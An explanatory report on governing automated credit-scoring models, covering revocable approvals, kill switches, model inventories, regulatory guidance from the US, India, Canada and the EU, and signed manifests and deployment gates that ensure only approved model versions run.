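# Kill switches and revocable approvals for models that make automated decisions

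## How an automated credit decision is made, approved and stopped

A credit scoring model is a computer program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay. At many lenders, other software then compares the score with a minimum and gives the applicant an answer within seconds, without any employee reading the application. This is cheap and consistent, but it also repeats errors consistently. If the data behind the score go wrong at noon, every later applicant gets a decision based on bad data until somebody notices and can intervene.

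Lenders have two main controls over a model that makes credit decisions. One is a revocable approval, a recorded permission that covers a particular version of the model and a particular use, and that the lender can withdraw. The other is a kill switch, a prepared way of halting the model while it is deciding cases. Both require some agreement on what "the model" is, which is harder to reach than it seems because much of what determines an applicant's result is outside the file that engineers usually call the model.

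The running example is an invented lender that makes personal loans online in the European Union. It scores 12,000 applications a day, or 500 an hour around the clock. It uses version 3.2 of its scoring model, which it has approved until 30 June 2027 for unsecured personal loans (loans with no house or car pledged against them) of up to 10,000 euros. It keeps an older version, 2.9, in reserve.

### One application from form to answer

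Suppose an applicant asks for 8,000 euros over four years. The web form collects income, rent and existing debts. The lender's system then fetches more data, mainly a repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records and sells reports on them. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify it appropriately. It bars them from using data from social networks or sensitive categories of data, such as health data. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

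Even at this first step, the outcome can change without any change to the model file. A bureau may change how it codes a missed payment, or the web team may reword the income question in a way that leads people to enter monthly instead of annual pay.

Next, software turns the raw data into features, the numbers that the model takes as input, such as the share of income that goes on debt or the months since the last missed payment. The American credit bureau Equifax had a fault at this step. CFPB (2025), the United States regulator for consumer finance, found in an order against the company that on 17 March 2022 Equifax changed code on the server that runs its scoring models, which made some features that depend on dates use a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models such as FICO's, which many American lenders use, ran on the wrong inputs until 8 April. By Equifax's own analysis,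 more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB found that "thousands" may have received worse credit terms, but did not count how many did.

The CFPB traced the error to "test code" that Equifax had put into live use, and nothing in those findings suggests that anyone altered the scoring models. Equifax also sold some of the faulty features to customers, so a lender's own model could produce wrong scores even though the lender had changed nothing. The fault lasted 22 days, during which the example lender would score 264,000 applications.

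The score itself comes third. A common and simple type of scoring model computes the probability of default, *p*, like this:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the applicant's features, and the b's are the weights stored in the model file. For example, suppose an applicant missed a payment 18 months ago, the weight on "months since the last missed payment" is −0.03, and all the terms together give z = −3.0. The probability of default is then about 4.7%. If the feature code uses a date that is stuck a year in the past, the missed payment appears to be 6 months old. This raises z by 12 × 0.03 to −2.64 and the probability to about 6.7%, even though the weights have not changed. A lender that rents its model from a supplier faces a further risk, because the supplier may update the model on its own schedule.

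Fourth, the system applies a cut-off and a set of policy rules. With a cut-off at 6%, the applicant gets the loan if the date is right and is refused if the date is stuck. Even with correct data, the lender could refuse the applicant by lowering the cut-off to 4.5%. Alongside the score, one policy rule may reject anyone whose repayments would exceed a set share of income, and another may send suspected fraud to an employee. Staff can usually edit both cut-offs and rules in a settings screen.

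*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) treats this separation as a design principle. Its model assigns probabilities to three outcomes: yes, no and "to be decided". A rule outside the model chooses the most likely outcome if at least one outcome reaches its threshold. Otherwise, the case goes to review. With probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 and every threshold at 0.70, the answer is yes. If the thresholds are raised to 0.75, the same case goes to a person, although its probabilities have not changed. The preprint has a single author, from a company, and its model reads short texts rather than loan files, so its accuracy figures have little bearing on credit. The effect of changing the thresholds follows from the arithmetic and does not depend on those figures.

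The fifth step is giving reasons. Under the European Union directive, the lender must tell applicants without delay that they have been refused. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also disclose that, along with the right to a human assessment and the way to contest the decision. An applicant may ask for a clear explanation of the logic involved. Lenders often generate reasons by finding the features that counted most against the applicant and looking up a prepared sentence for each. That lookup table can also change, or fail to change when the features do. The applicant with the stuck date would read that a recent missed payment counted against them, which is accurate about the calculation but wrong about what the applicant did.

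The last step is to record the decision. The directive obliges the lender to document its procedures and the information it used, but reconstructing a decision later takes more than that. Chandrasekaran lists an identifier for the input, the model and its version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final result. In the United Arab Emirates, CBUAE's *Governance* guidelines add the code of each version and the original training data, and set a minimum of five years for keeping it all. These details matter when something goes wrong. If the lender logs only "model 3.2" and someone changes the cut-off on a Tuesday, the entries from Monday and Wednesday look alike, and no one can identify the people affected by the change.

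### What the lender approves

From here on, a *model version* therefore means one fixed combination of model file, data preparation, feature definitions, settings and cut-offs. The example lender counts its policy rules among the settings. Changing any part creates a different version, even if the file name stays the same. Financial supervisors also define models broadly. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for consultation, counts decision rules as part of a model. It even covers a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices, if the bank acts on the result.

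A version fixes only what the lender controls. The bureau's data and the people who apply can still change. *Drift* is a change in applicants, data or behaviour that makes a model less reliable than it was at approval.

*Validation* is an independent check, made before approval, that the model is sound and fit for its intended use. An *approval* is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, that a version may be used within a scope for a period. The *approved scope* is the products, customers, places and kinds of decision for which the lender may use the version. A lender can easily breach this scope by accident. If the marketing department raises the maximum loan on the web form to 15,000 euros, version 3.2 will score the larger loans just as it does the smaller ones, without showing an error message.

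An approval can end by *expiry* or *revocation*. It expires at the end of a date set in advance, which is 30 June 2027 for version 3.2, without anyone making a further decision. Revocation withdraws the approval earlier and requires someone to decide to do so.

Lenders keep these facts in a *model inventory*, a register of the organisation's models and their owners, uses, approvals and status. From May 2027, Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, will apply *Guideline E-23* (2025), under which the entry for any model with more than negligible risk should include its version, approved uses, limitations and next review date. A review date is weaker than an expiry date because the guideline attaches no automatic consequence to missing a review.

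A *model registry* is software that stores model versions and their approval status for deployment. Unlike the inventory, which is for people to consult, the registry can supply data to a check that runs before each decision. The check may compare digests (short fingerprints computed from files, which change if any part of a file changes) to confirm that the approved files are the ones in use. If it cannot confirm the approval, perhaps because the registry is offline, the system must either refuse to decide (*failing closed*) or carry on (*failing open*).

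### Stopping a decision, stopping a model, withdrawing permission

People use "switching off the model" to mean three different acts. The Reserve Bank of India lists all three in its draft, asking banks for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements", but doesn't define any of the terms.

| Act | Effect on live decisions | Effect on the approval | Typical occasion |
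|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one decision | One case goes to an employee; the model continues with the rest | None | An applicant contests a refusal |
| Stopping the model | The model decides nothing; something else takes over | None | Corrupt data arrive from the bureau |
| Withdrawing permission | None, until a person or software acts on it | It ends or narrows | A validator finds the model unfit for its use |

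The first act is open to applicants under European consumer law, which lets anyone whose assessment involved automated processing give the lender their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A review can correct an individual case, but it does not help the other 499 applicants in the same hour. Employees who review cases one at a time may also be slow to see that the cases share a cause.

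A *kill switch*, which performs the second act, is a prepared means of halting a live model at once, without a new software release. A release takes time to write, test and install, and the model would keep making decisions in the meantime. Using the switch does not imply that the model is bad. If the bureau sends corrupt data, for example, halting version 3.2 can be the right thing to do even if the model is sound and its approval is intact.

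A model's approval can be revoked even if the model has not malfunctioned. Under the CBUAE's model management standards, for instance, a bank must take a model out of production while its stakeholders disagree about the model's objective, however well it predicts. An approval can also be narrowed instead of revoked. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, firms should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI service if they cannot bring its risks within acceptable limits. The example lender might similarly restrict version 3.2 to loans of up to 5,000 euros.

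Revoking a model's approval and stopping the model are separate acts, and confusing them has measurable consequences. Suppose the lender revokes the approval of version 3.2 at 5 p.m. on a Friday by changing its status in the inventory, but the inventory isn't connected to the live system. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the model will have decided another 32,000 applications without approval. The opposite mistake is to halt the model but leave its approval in place when the model itself is at fault. An engineer who finds it idle and still listed as approved then has good reason to turn it back on.

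None of the three acts automatically undoes the model's earlier decisions. The European Union directive also forbids a lender to cancel a credit agreement, or change it to the borrower's detriment, because the lender assessed creditworthiness incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender can still offer loans to people it wrongly refused, but it must honour the loans it wrongly granted, so each hour of delay in stopping a model that approves too many loans adds losses that the lender cannot reverse.

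Applications keep arriving after a stop, at 500 an hour. The *fallback* is whatever handles them in the meantime: an earlier version, simple rules, human staff or a queue. A *rollback* is a return to an earlier approved version. The example lender would return to version 2.9, which by the definition above includes its data preparation, features and cut-offs. Loading the old model file with the new feature code would create a third version that nobody has validated or approved.

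### Who does what, and four views of what matters most

Canadian and Indian supervisors divide the work among much the same roles. The *developer* designs, builds and documents the model. The *owner* coordinates its development, use and monitoring, and is responsible for keeping it in line with its intended use. The *validator*, whom OSFI calls the reviewer, checks the model independently of the people who built it. The *approver*, often a committee, decides whether the lender may use it. OSFI allows the owner to also be the developer. Singapore's required inventory must include the names of the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

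Neither the Canadian nor the Indian list of defined roles includes a fifth role, the *stop authority*, which is the named person or role entitled to use the kill switch without asking permission. Some laws on automated systems require that a person be able to stop them. The approver is a poor candidate for this role if it is a committee that meets once a month. The developer will often be the first to understand a fault, but has a stake in the model's success.

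People disagree about which part of this system deserves the most attention. Some think safety comes mainly from deciding carefully who may approve which model for what use, and from keeping that decision under review. Others think the software itself must block any version without a valid approval, because a written rule alone cannot control a system that makes 500 decisions an hour. A third group gives priority to having a person who can stop the model, because no approval process or automatic check covers every failure and somebody must be free to act on a suspicion. A fourth group gives priority to having something safe ready to take over, because without it people will hesitate to stop a model, or do harm by stopping it.

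A lender can combine all four approaches, and many of the controls depend on one another. Software can enforce only the approvals that somebody has recorded, and without a fallback, the person with authority to stop a model must either let bad decisions continue or halt decisions altogether. The approaches differ in which control to build first and which to rely on when the others have failed.

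## The case for approval through governance

Somebody has to decide what a model is fit to do before software can enforce an approval or a manager can withdraw one. People who put governance first think safety depends mostly on who makes that decision, what evidence they use, and how often they review it. They think a supervisor should expect every lender to have written policies, a model inventory, independent validation and named people in charge, but let each lender choose its own technical controls.

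Their best argument is that a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still be the wrong model for the job. The three US federal banking agencies write in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Suppose the example lender's committee had carelessly approved version 3.2, which its developers had built on the records of salaried employees, for loans to small businesses. Every automatic check would pass, because the right files would be running within the approved scope. Only a person who understood the model and the customers could see the mistake.

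SR 26-2 uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Standing matters because a validator who finds a flaw may be unable to get it fixed if the sales department can overrule them.

Firms also differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all. The agencies point out that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that what works at one bank may fail at another. A lender with one scoring model can have its chief risk officer read every validation report, while a large bank may have thousands of models, many of them minor forecasting tools that affect no customer directly.

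Supervisors deal with this variety through *risk tiers*, classes that determine how much scrutiny a model gets. Tiers let a bank validate its high-risk models more often without adding staff. A hypothetical bank with 1,000 models and enough staff for 200 thorough validations a year could validate every model once in five years. A fault that arises at a random moment would then wait two and a half years on average for the next validation. If the bank instead validates 80 high-tier models every year and 320 middle-tier models every four years, it uses 160 validations a year, and the average wait for a high-tier model drops to six months. The remaining 40 validations have to cover 600 models, so each of those is validated only once in 15 years. The scheme therefore depends on putting models in the right tier and on noticing when a minor model becomes important. For models that a bank considers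 immaterial, SR 26-2 suggests little more than identifying them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that would make them material.

Governance also covers models that the lender cannot inspect. If a supplier runs a fraud score on its own servers, the lender has no access to the model file, but it can still decide whether to rely on the score. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that India's central bank accepts other forms of validation in such cases. A lender may test the outputs against benchmarks set beforehand, compare past predictions with what later happened, and check whether the outputs are stable. The lender remains accountable for the results even if the supplier has certified the model.

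### American guidance from 2011 to 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, and the Federal Reserve issued their first joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's version was SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, and the OCC withdrew its model risk handbook and a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

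The new text is short and leaves much to the banks. It sets no interval for validation, whose timing and frequency may vary with a model's purpose, its method, the changes made to it and the data available. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The agencies also do not ask banks to state how long a model should remain valid. They mention approval only in passing and do not say who should give it or when it should end.

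They treat the inventory similarly. They describe keeping one as common industry practice and say that an effective inventory holds enough information for the bank to understand its model risks. Unlike the Canadian guideline, they don't list the fields an inventory should include.

The agencies also state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An American bank could therefore keep no model inventory without drawing criticism for ignoring SR 26-2, but if it then lost track of a failing credit model and made large losses, its supervisor could act on the unsafe practice.

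Supporters of governance can defend this arrangement because an examiner who cannot cite a missing form has to ask a more useful question, whether the bank actually controls its models. The drawback is that an examiner who finds a weak process before it has caused harm must now show that the weakness is itself unsafe or unsound. A bank that disagrees can cite the agencies' own statement that practices properly vary.

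SR 26-2 does not call for a way to halt a model. When a model performs worse than expected, the agencies suggest that a bank consider overlays (corrections that staff apply to a model's output), adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment, and elsewhere they mention limits on use. They also say that a monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to issues. A bank could include a stop prepared in advance among those procedures, but the agencies do not suggest it. Unless the bank has some way to stop the model, the model keeps making decisions while staff apply overlays or redevelop it.

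The guidance is narrow in three respects. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to organisations with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, although it may matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because they are new and changing fast. The guidance covers ordinary scoring models, including those that use machine learning. But if an American lender added a language model to read payslips or write the reasons for a refusal, the guidance would not apply to that part of the process, and the bank's general risk management would have to cover it. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative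 and agentic systems.

These exclusions somewhat weaken the argument that broad principles age better than technical rules, because the agencies did not apply their principles to the newest technology. More charitably, the agencies may have preferred to admit ignorance rather than guess. The case for SR 26-2 rests more on judgement than on measurement. The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but publish no count of the failures that the old guidance prevented or missed.

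### India's draft and what became of it

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) first made more detailed demands, then relaxed many of them. Its first draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), covered models that lenders use to select borrowers, score them and price their loans. A committee on the responsible use of AI reported in August 2025. On 24 June 2026 the RBI issued a new draft covering models of every kind and invited comments until 24 July (RBI, 2026).

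Under the June draft, a board committee would approve every high-risk model, and no firm could use a model missing from its inventory. Business Standard's *RBI's AI risk framework to strengthen governance, oversight of AI models* quotes a favourable view from Ajay Sirikonda, a partner at the consultancy EY India. He argued that banks had held back from AI partly because nobody knew what was allowed. He expected clear rules to speed up most uses and the extra governance to fall mainly on high-stakes areas such as credit and pricing. EY sells advice on this kind of compliance. Sirikonda also thought that putting the rules into practice would be the harder part.

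Objections to the draft guidelines concerned both their burden and their lack of detail. Express Computer's *RBI's draft guidelines push banks toward AI kill switches and board oversight* (2026) warned of higher costs and more internal coordination, especially at large banks with thousands of models. Mint's opinion article *Financial institutions in India have unanswered questions about AI governance* drew on conversations with bankers, lawyers, auditors and regulators to argue that firms now knew what they had to achieve but not how. It also cited a central bank survey of about 600 institutions, of which only 21% were using or developing AI. This figure supports both objections, because firms with no experience most need instructions but have the least use for an elaborate system.

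The central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026 and came down on the side of flexibility. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, it declined requests for standard tiering tables, templates and uniform standards, including standards for kill switches, though it kept the expectation that firms have them. The main changes, as Mint and Kumari report them, are these:

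| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | Final text of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-risk models | Risk committee of the board | Senior management committee |
| What counts as a model | Any tool with a material effect on decisions, including decision rules | Excludes fixed rules that use no statistical, economic, financial or analytical theory |
| Inventory | Models in use, inactive, under development or decommissioned | Models in use or decommissioned |
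| Keeping records of decommissioned models | At least ten years | A period that the firm sets in its own policy |
| Validation | Before and after deployment, with a general procedure for exceptions | May follow deployment in exceptional circumstances, with controls and approvals |

Press reports conflict on the first row. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) says the board's risk committee approves high-risk models under the final text. Kumari's account is more likely to be right, because EconoTimes may be following the draft's wording. It refers to board-approved "frameworks", the draft's term, which Mint says the final text replaced with a board-approved policy.

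If Kumari is right, this is a real change for approvals. A board committee may meet only a few times a year, and its members are rarely specialists in statistics. Senior managers can decide sooner and probably know the models better. They are also closer to the people whose bonuses depend on lending, which makes the validator's independence more important.

The change to exceptions matters at least as much. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India asked firms to define who may grant an exception, what extra requirements apply and the deadline for fixing the problem. It also wanted the board's risk committee to oversee models approved by exception. The final text still requires controls and approvals for early use, according to Mint, but it sets no effective date and lets firms choose when to adopt the guidance. The central bank describes the document as broad principles that firms should adapt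 to their size, complexity and risks.

India and the United States started from different positions but now take similar approaches. Both exclude simple rules from the definition of a model, allow some models to run before validation, and let firms match controls to the risk. They differ on AI. Kumari reports that the Indian guidance covers generative and autonomous systems and adds safeguards for them.

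### An inventory entry for version 3.2

None of these texts binds the example lender, which operates in the European Union, but it can borrow from them. The entry below combines the fields in the Indian draft with those in the Canadian guideline and adds a field for the end of the approval. The names and details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Personal loan score 3.2: model file, data preparation, feature definitions, cut-off of 6% and policy rules |
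| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Developer | Credit analytics team |
| Validator | Model risk unit |
| Approver | Credit model committee |
| Risk tier | High |
| Approved scope | Unsecured personal loans of up to 10,000 euros, online applications |
| Approval ends | 30 June 2027 |
| Next review | 15 January 2027 |
| Depends on | Credit bureau's repayment history; income check |
| Feeds into | Loan pricing model |
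| Limitations | Few self-employed applicants in the data used to build it |
| Findings still open | Validator asks for a separate test on self-employed applicants |
| Status | In use |

Version 3.2 is a simple formula, and a careless method of assigning tiers could hide how much depends on it. Suppose the lender rates each model from 1 to 5 for importance and for complexity, then takes the average. Version 3.2 handles 12,000 applications a day, so it scores 5 for importance, but it scores only 1 for complexity. The average of 3 puts it in a middle tier. The Reserve Bank of India's draft warns that low complexity should not unduly reduce the tier of a highly material model. Taking the higher of the two ratings instead puts version 3.2 in the top tier, where it gets a more senior approver, more frequent validation and closer monitoring.

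The dependency fields help when something outside the lender changes. If the bureau announces a new code for missed payments, staff can search the inventory for every model that takes the bureau's data and warn the owners before the change takes effect. Staff can also see that a wrong score from version 3.2 would distort loan prices, even for applicants who get their loan.

The first row goes further than the American guidance or the final Indian text would require. Suppose one of the lender's policy rules refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. Unless this fixed rule rests on a statistical or financial theory, it is not a model under either definition. A lender that registered only what those definitions cover could raise the limit to 50% without changing the entry, even though thousands of applicants would get a different answer. Mint reports that the Indian central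 bank still expects appropriate governance for such tools where they are material. Listing the rules as part of the version is the simplest way to provide that governance.

An entry like this also gives the lender grounds for restricting a model. Under the Indian draft, a firm whose model exceeds its risk appetite should take timely action and report this to the board's risk committee. The firm may tighten controls, or restrict, repair or decommission the model. If the test on self-employed applicants went badly, the committee could remove them from the approved scope and keep the approval for everyone else. Someone would then have to make sure the live system sent those applications elsewhere.

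### Using a model before validation is complete

Using a model before it has been validated is the hardest case for governance, because validation is meant to prevent reliance on unchecked models. SR 26-2 allows such use when, for example, a bank has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

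The bureau might give the example lender two weeks' notice that it will stop supplying a field that version 3.2 relies on. The developers might have a version 3.3 that works without the field but still needs six weeks of independent validation. Refusing every exception would force the lender to stop using a scoring model or to run version 3.2 without the field. Either could be worse than using a well-built model that the validator has not finished checking.

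A cautious committee might allow version 3.3 to decide a tenth of applications, and only for loans of up to 3,000 euros, while employees handle as many of the others as they can. If that tenth comes to 1,200 applications a day, the new version would still make 50,400 decisions in six weeks, compared with 504,000 without a cap. An undiscovered flaw would then affect a tenth as many people, and the financial damage would be less than a tenth as large because the loans are smaller.

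Governance is supposed to supply the judgement behind such an exception, and a fixed rule would do this badly. The weak point is the end of the six weeks, because SR 26-2 sets no deadline for finishing the validation, and once a model appears to be working, the people who depend on it have little reason to hurry. The Indian draft's requirement of a timeline for exceptions was a sensible answer to this. A lender can write an end date into the exception even if its supervisor doesn't require one.

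### When the register and the servers disagree

The main objection to relying on governance is that an inventory describes a system but does not control it. The entry for version 3.2 may be complete, approved and accurate when written, but it will not change if the servers run something else. This can happen when an engineer installs an urgent fix at night and forgets to report it, when a test setting is left on in live use, or when one of four servers misses an update and keeps running version 3.1.

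The fault at Equifax lasted 22 days. A register with a correct entry for every model file would not have revealed it, because the error was in the code that prepared features.

Defenders of governance can reply that good governance has always involved more than keeping a register. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks firms to involve their technology staff in deployment, to log changes, versions and approvals, and to make sure that a model's outputs are replicated and stable in the live environment. The lender could check replication by running a few hundred stored applications through the live system and comparing the results with scores the validator has already computed. If the scores differ, some part of the version is wrong. This comparison would catch many faults on the day of release, but the lender would have to keep repeating it to catch one that an engineer introduced a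 week later.

Finding later faults is partly the job of internal auditors, who check the organisation's controls and are independent of the people who run them. The Indian draft calls audit the third line of defence, after the model's owner and the independent risk and validation staff. Under SR 26-2, if a bank includes internal audit in its model risk management, the auditors assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out its policies. They generally do not repeat the validation. An auditor could compare the entry for version 3.2 with what is on the servers.

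How well this works depends on which models the auditor checks and how often. If five of the bank's 1,000 models differ from their entries, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. Tiers help because the auditor can check all 80 high-tier models and sample the rest. The interval between audits is harder to deal with. If the only check is a yearly audit, a mismatch that arises at a random moment lasts six months on average, and in that time the example lender decides about 2.2 million applications. A monthly comparison reduces this to 180,000, and a nightly one to 6,000.

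The defenders' best answer is proportionality. A lender that takes its own tiers seriously would compare the register with the servers every night for version 3.2, and perhaps once a year for a minor forecasting tool. Supervisors don't need to prescribe the software for that, and a rule requiring nightly checks of every model would waste money on models that hardly matter.

But proportionality permits the nightly check without requiring it. An American bank that never compares its model inventory with what its servers are running breaches no enforceable standard in SR 26-2, and an Indian bank may choose when to start applying the new guidance. Firms that already manage their models well are the most likely to install the check. If the check only sends a report, the wrong version keeps running until someone reads the report and acts. If a mismatch arises just after one night's check, the lender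 can decide 12,000 applications before the next check finds it.

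## The case for software that runs only approved versions

Engineers who want more than a nightly comparison would have the system check that its version is approved before it makes any decision. The same rule then applies to planned releases and late-night fixes. An engineer who forgets to report a change finds out within minutes, because the new version does not start. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an unapproved version from making decisions about applicants.

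### From a list of files to a signed approval

The check needs an exact description of what the committee approved. Engineers write it as a *manifest*, a list of every component of the version with the digest of each. The manifest for version 3.2 might look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

```
model file             scorecard.json     9f2c...
data preparation       prepare.py         41d7...
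feature definitions    features.py        c80a...
cut-offs and rules     settings.json      7be3...
refusal reasons        reasons.json       05f9...

digest of this list                       d61e...
```

SHA-256, a common way to compute digests, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually displayed as 64 characters. If someone lowers the cut-off from 6% to 4.5%, the settings file gets a different digest, which changes the list and therefore the list's own digest. Comparing that final digest shows whether anything differs, and comparing the lists line by line shows which component. Correcting a spelling mistake in a refusal reason changes the digests just as a new cut-off does, so the lender has to decide separately which edits need a new approval.

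A list of file digests is safer than one digest of all the files joined end to end. Files containing "12" and "3" would get the same joined digest as files containing "1" and "23", because both pairs join as "123". *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) defines a model's expected digest over such a list and rejects simple joining as ill-defined.

Cut-offs and policy rules are harder to include in the manifest because lenders often keep them in a database behind a settings screen. The lender has to export them to a file in a fixed order and format, or the same settings could produce two different digests. The check doesn't cover anything the manifest omits, so a manifest that listed only the scoring models would not have caught the fault at Equifax.

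The digest must also come from the file that the server runs. This isn't always the file that the validator tested, because teams often convert a model to another format for speed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem in language models, which people convert into smaller, less precise files so that ordinary computers can run them. A signature on the original doesn't cover the converted file. None of the 198 popular collections of converted files in the study recorded the full conditions of the conversion, such as the processor type and the settings used to build the conversion program, so an outsider cannot simply repeat the conversion and compare digests.

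Some files could still be reproduced with more information. In a trial on four collections, none of the main files could be reproduced from the published information alone. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, seven of eight files were bit-for-bit identical on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. The result of zero in 198 also partly reflects the file format, which has no field for these conditions. A lender that converts its own model can record them and have the validator test the converted file.

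The approver then signs a statement about the manifest. A digital signature uses a pair of keys: the approver creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody later alters a single character of the statement, the check fails. The statement for version 3.2 could contain the following:

```
manifest digest      d61e...
product              unsecured personal loan
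channel              online
maximum amount       10,000 euros
valid from           1 July 2026
valid until          30 June 2027
validation report    digest b37a...
approver             credit model committee
```

The digest of the validation report ties the approval to the evidence the committee saw. If someone later substitutes a more favourable report, its digest will not match.

A published format covers part of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a model with its digest, and a single signature that covers the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so a company can sign a model without repackaging it. The format also has an optional section for custom notes, which could hold a loan limit or an end date, but this section was not yet supported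 in June 2025. A lender using the format then would have needed a separate statement of scope and dates.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), leaves it to the organisation that uses a model to decide which trust policies to enforce. The example lender could therefore require its supplier's signature as proof of origin and still refuse to run the model until its own committee has signed.

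Someone must also control the private keys, because a developer who can use the committee's key can approve their own model. Requiring signatures from both the validator and the committee makes this harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes a similar argument for models to which several companies contribute, since a single signature cannot show who is responsible for which part.

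The signing software can check a statement before signing it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes this step for language models that call other software. Any manifest that lacks authorisation, is out of date or has inconsistent fields fails a policy check and is never signed. At the example lender, the same step could reject an approval that has no end date.

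### What registries and deployment gates check

Commercial registries already store an approval status. In SageMaker, the machine learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a registered version can be approved, rejected or awaiting a manual decision. AWS's *CreateModelPackage* states that a version in a model group must have the status "Approved" before anyone can deploy it. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, approving a version can start its deployment automatically. In the project templates that AWS supplies, rejecting an approved version deploys the latest version that is still approved. For the example lender, rejecting 3.2 would bring back 2.9 if 2.9 were the latest version still approved.

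This is close to what the engineers want, but the status is a single word, with no place for a loan limit or an end date. AWS lets users attach up to 50 extra properties to a version, and the lender could record both there, but its own software would have to read and enforce them. The status also doesn't prove that a person approved anything. AWS notes that users can write code that sets the status based on a performance result, so an auditor who finds "Approved" still has to find out who or what set it.

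MLflow, an open-source registry, numbers versions automatically and lets users attach tags such as "validation_status:approved". A tag is only a label, so the lender must connect it to something that can block a deployment. MLflow also offers aliases, which are names that users can move from one version to another. If the live software loads whichever version has the alias "champion", moving the alias changes the model in use without any change to that software. This speeds up unapproved changes as well as releases and rollbacks.

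A *deployment gate* checks a lender's software before it moves from storage to the servers that run it. Google Cloud offers one called Binary Authorization for container images, which package a program with what it needs to run. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describes how a person or an automated process signs the digest of a finished image, creating an attestation, which is a signed statement about that image. When someone tries to deploy the image, the gate looks for the attestation and verifies its signature with the public key. The operator can require a separate attestation from each person or process that has to check the image. If one is missing, the gate blocks the deployment and writes the reason to an audit log, according to Google Cloud.

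An operator can also run the gate in a trial mode, where it lets everything through and logs what it would have blocked. This is useful for a few weeks, as long as someone then turns on enforcement.

The gate acts only when someone deploys an image, so it doesn't stop a running image whose approval has ended. Google has a feature that periodically compares running images with the current policy. If the lender tightens its policy after a deployment, the feature logs the programs that now violate it, according to Google Cloud. Logging doesn't stop a model, so the lender would need another way to shut down one whose approval it has revoked.

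*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that allows, blocks or quarantines a model and leaves a machine-readable record each time. The gate verifies signatures and records of origin "when present". A lender should treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise anyone could get an unapproved version through by omitting the signature.

### Checking the files when the model loads

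A gate can pass a deployment without checking the model. Kliukovkin explains how this happens in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. Operators usually keep the model outside the container image, because models are large and teams retrain them on a different schedule from the rest of the software. The gate checks the image before the server starts and downloads the model from a storage service. If someone has replaced the model in storage, the server runs the replacement.

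Kliukovkin therefore proposes a check in the program that downloads the model. The check would compare the downloaded files' digest with the expected one, and could also verify a signature. The server would not start if the digest differed, a required signature were missing or the verifier crashed. An attacker who can replace the model in storage can also delete the signature beside it, so a check that tolerated missing signatures would be easy to defeat.

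The design was still under review when Kliukovkin published it, and KServe had not adopted it. In Kliukovkin's measurements for 140 gigabytes, the size of a large language model, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards to compute it added 53%. A scoring model like version 3.2 takes up a few megabytes at most, so either method would be fast enough. The time needed to verify signatures has not been measured.

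A valid signature does not show that a version is current. Someone who controls the storage could restore version 2.7, which the lender withdrew long ago, along with its genuine signature. Kliukovkin would require the expected model name and, where available, the version, but does not resolve how to check that the version is current. The example lender can address this by checking the digest against the approvals now in force, rather than checking only that the committee once signed the version.

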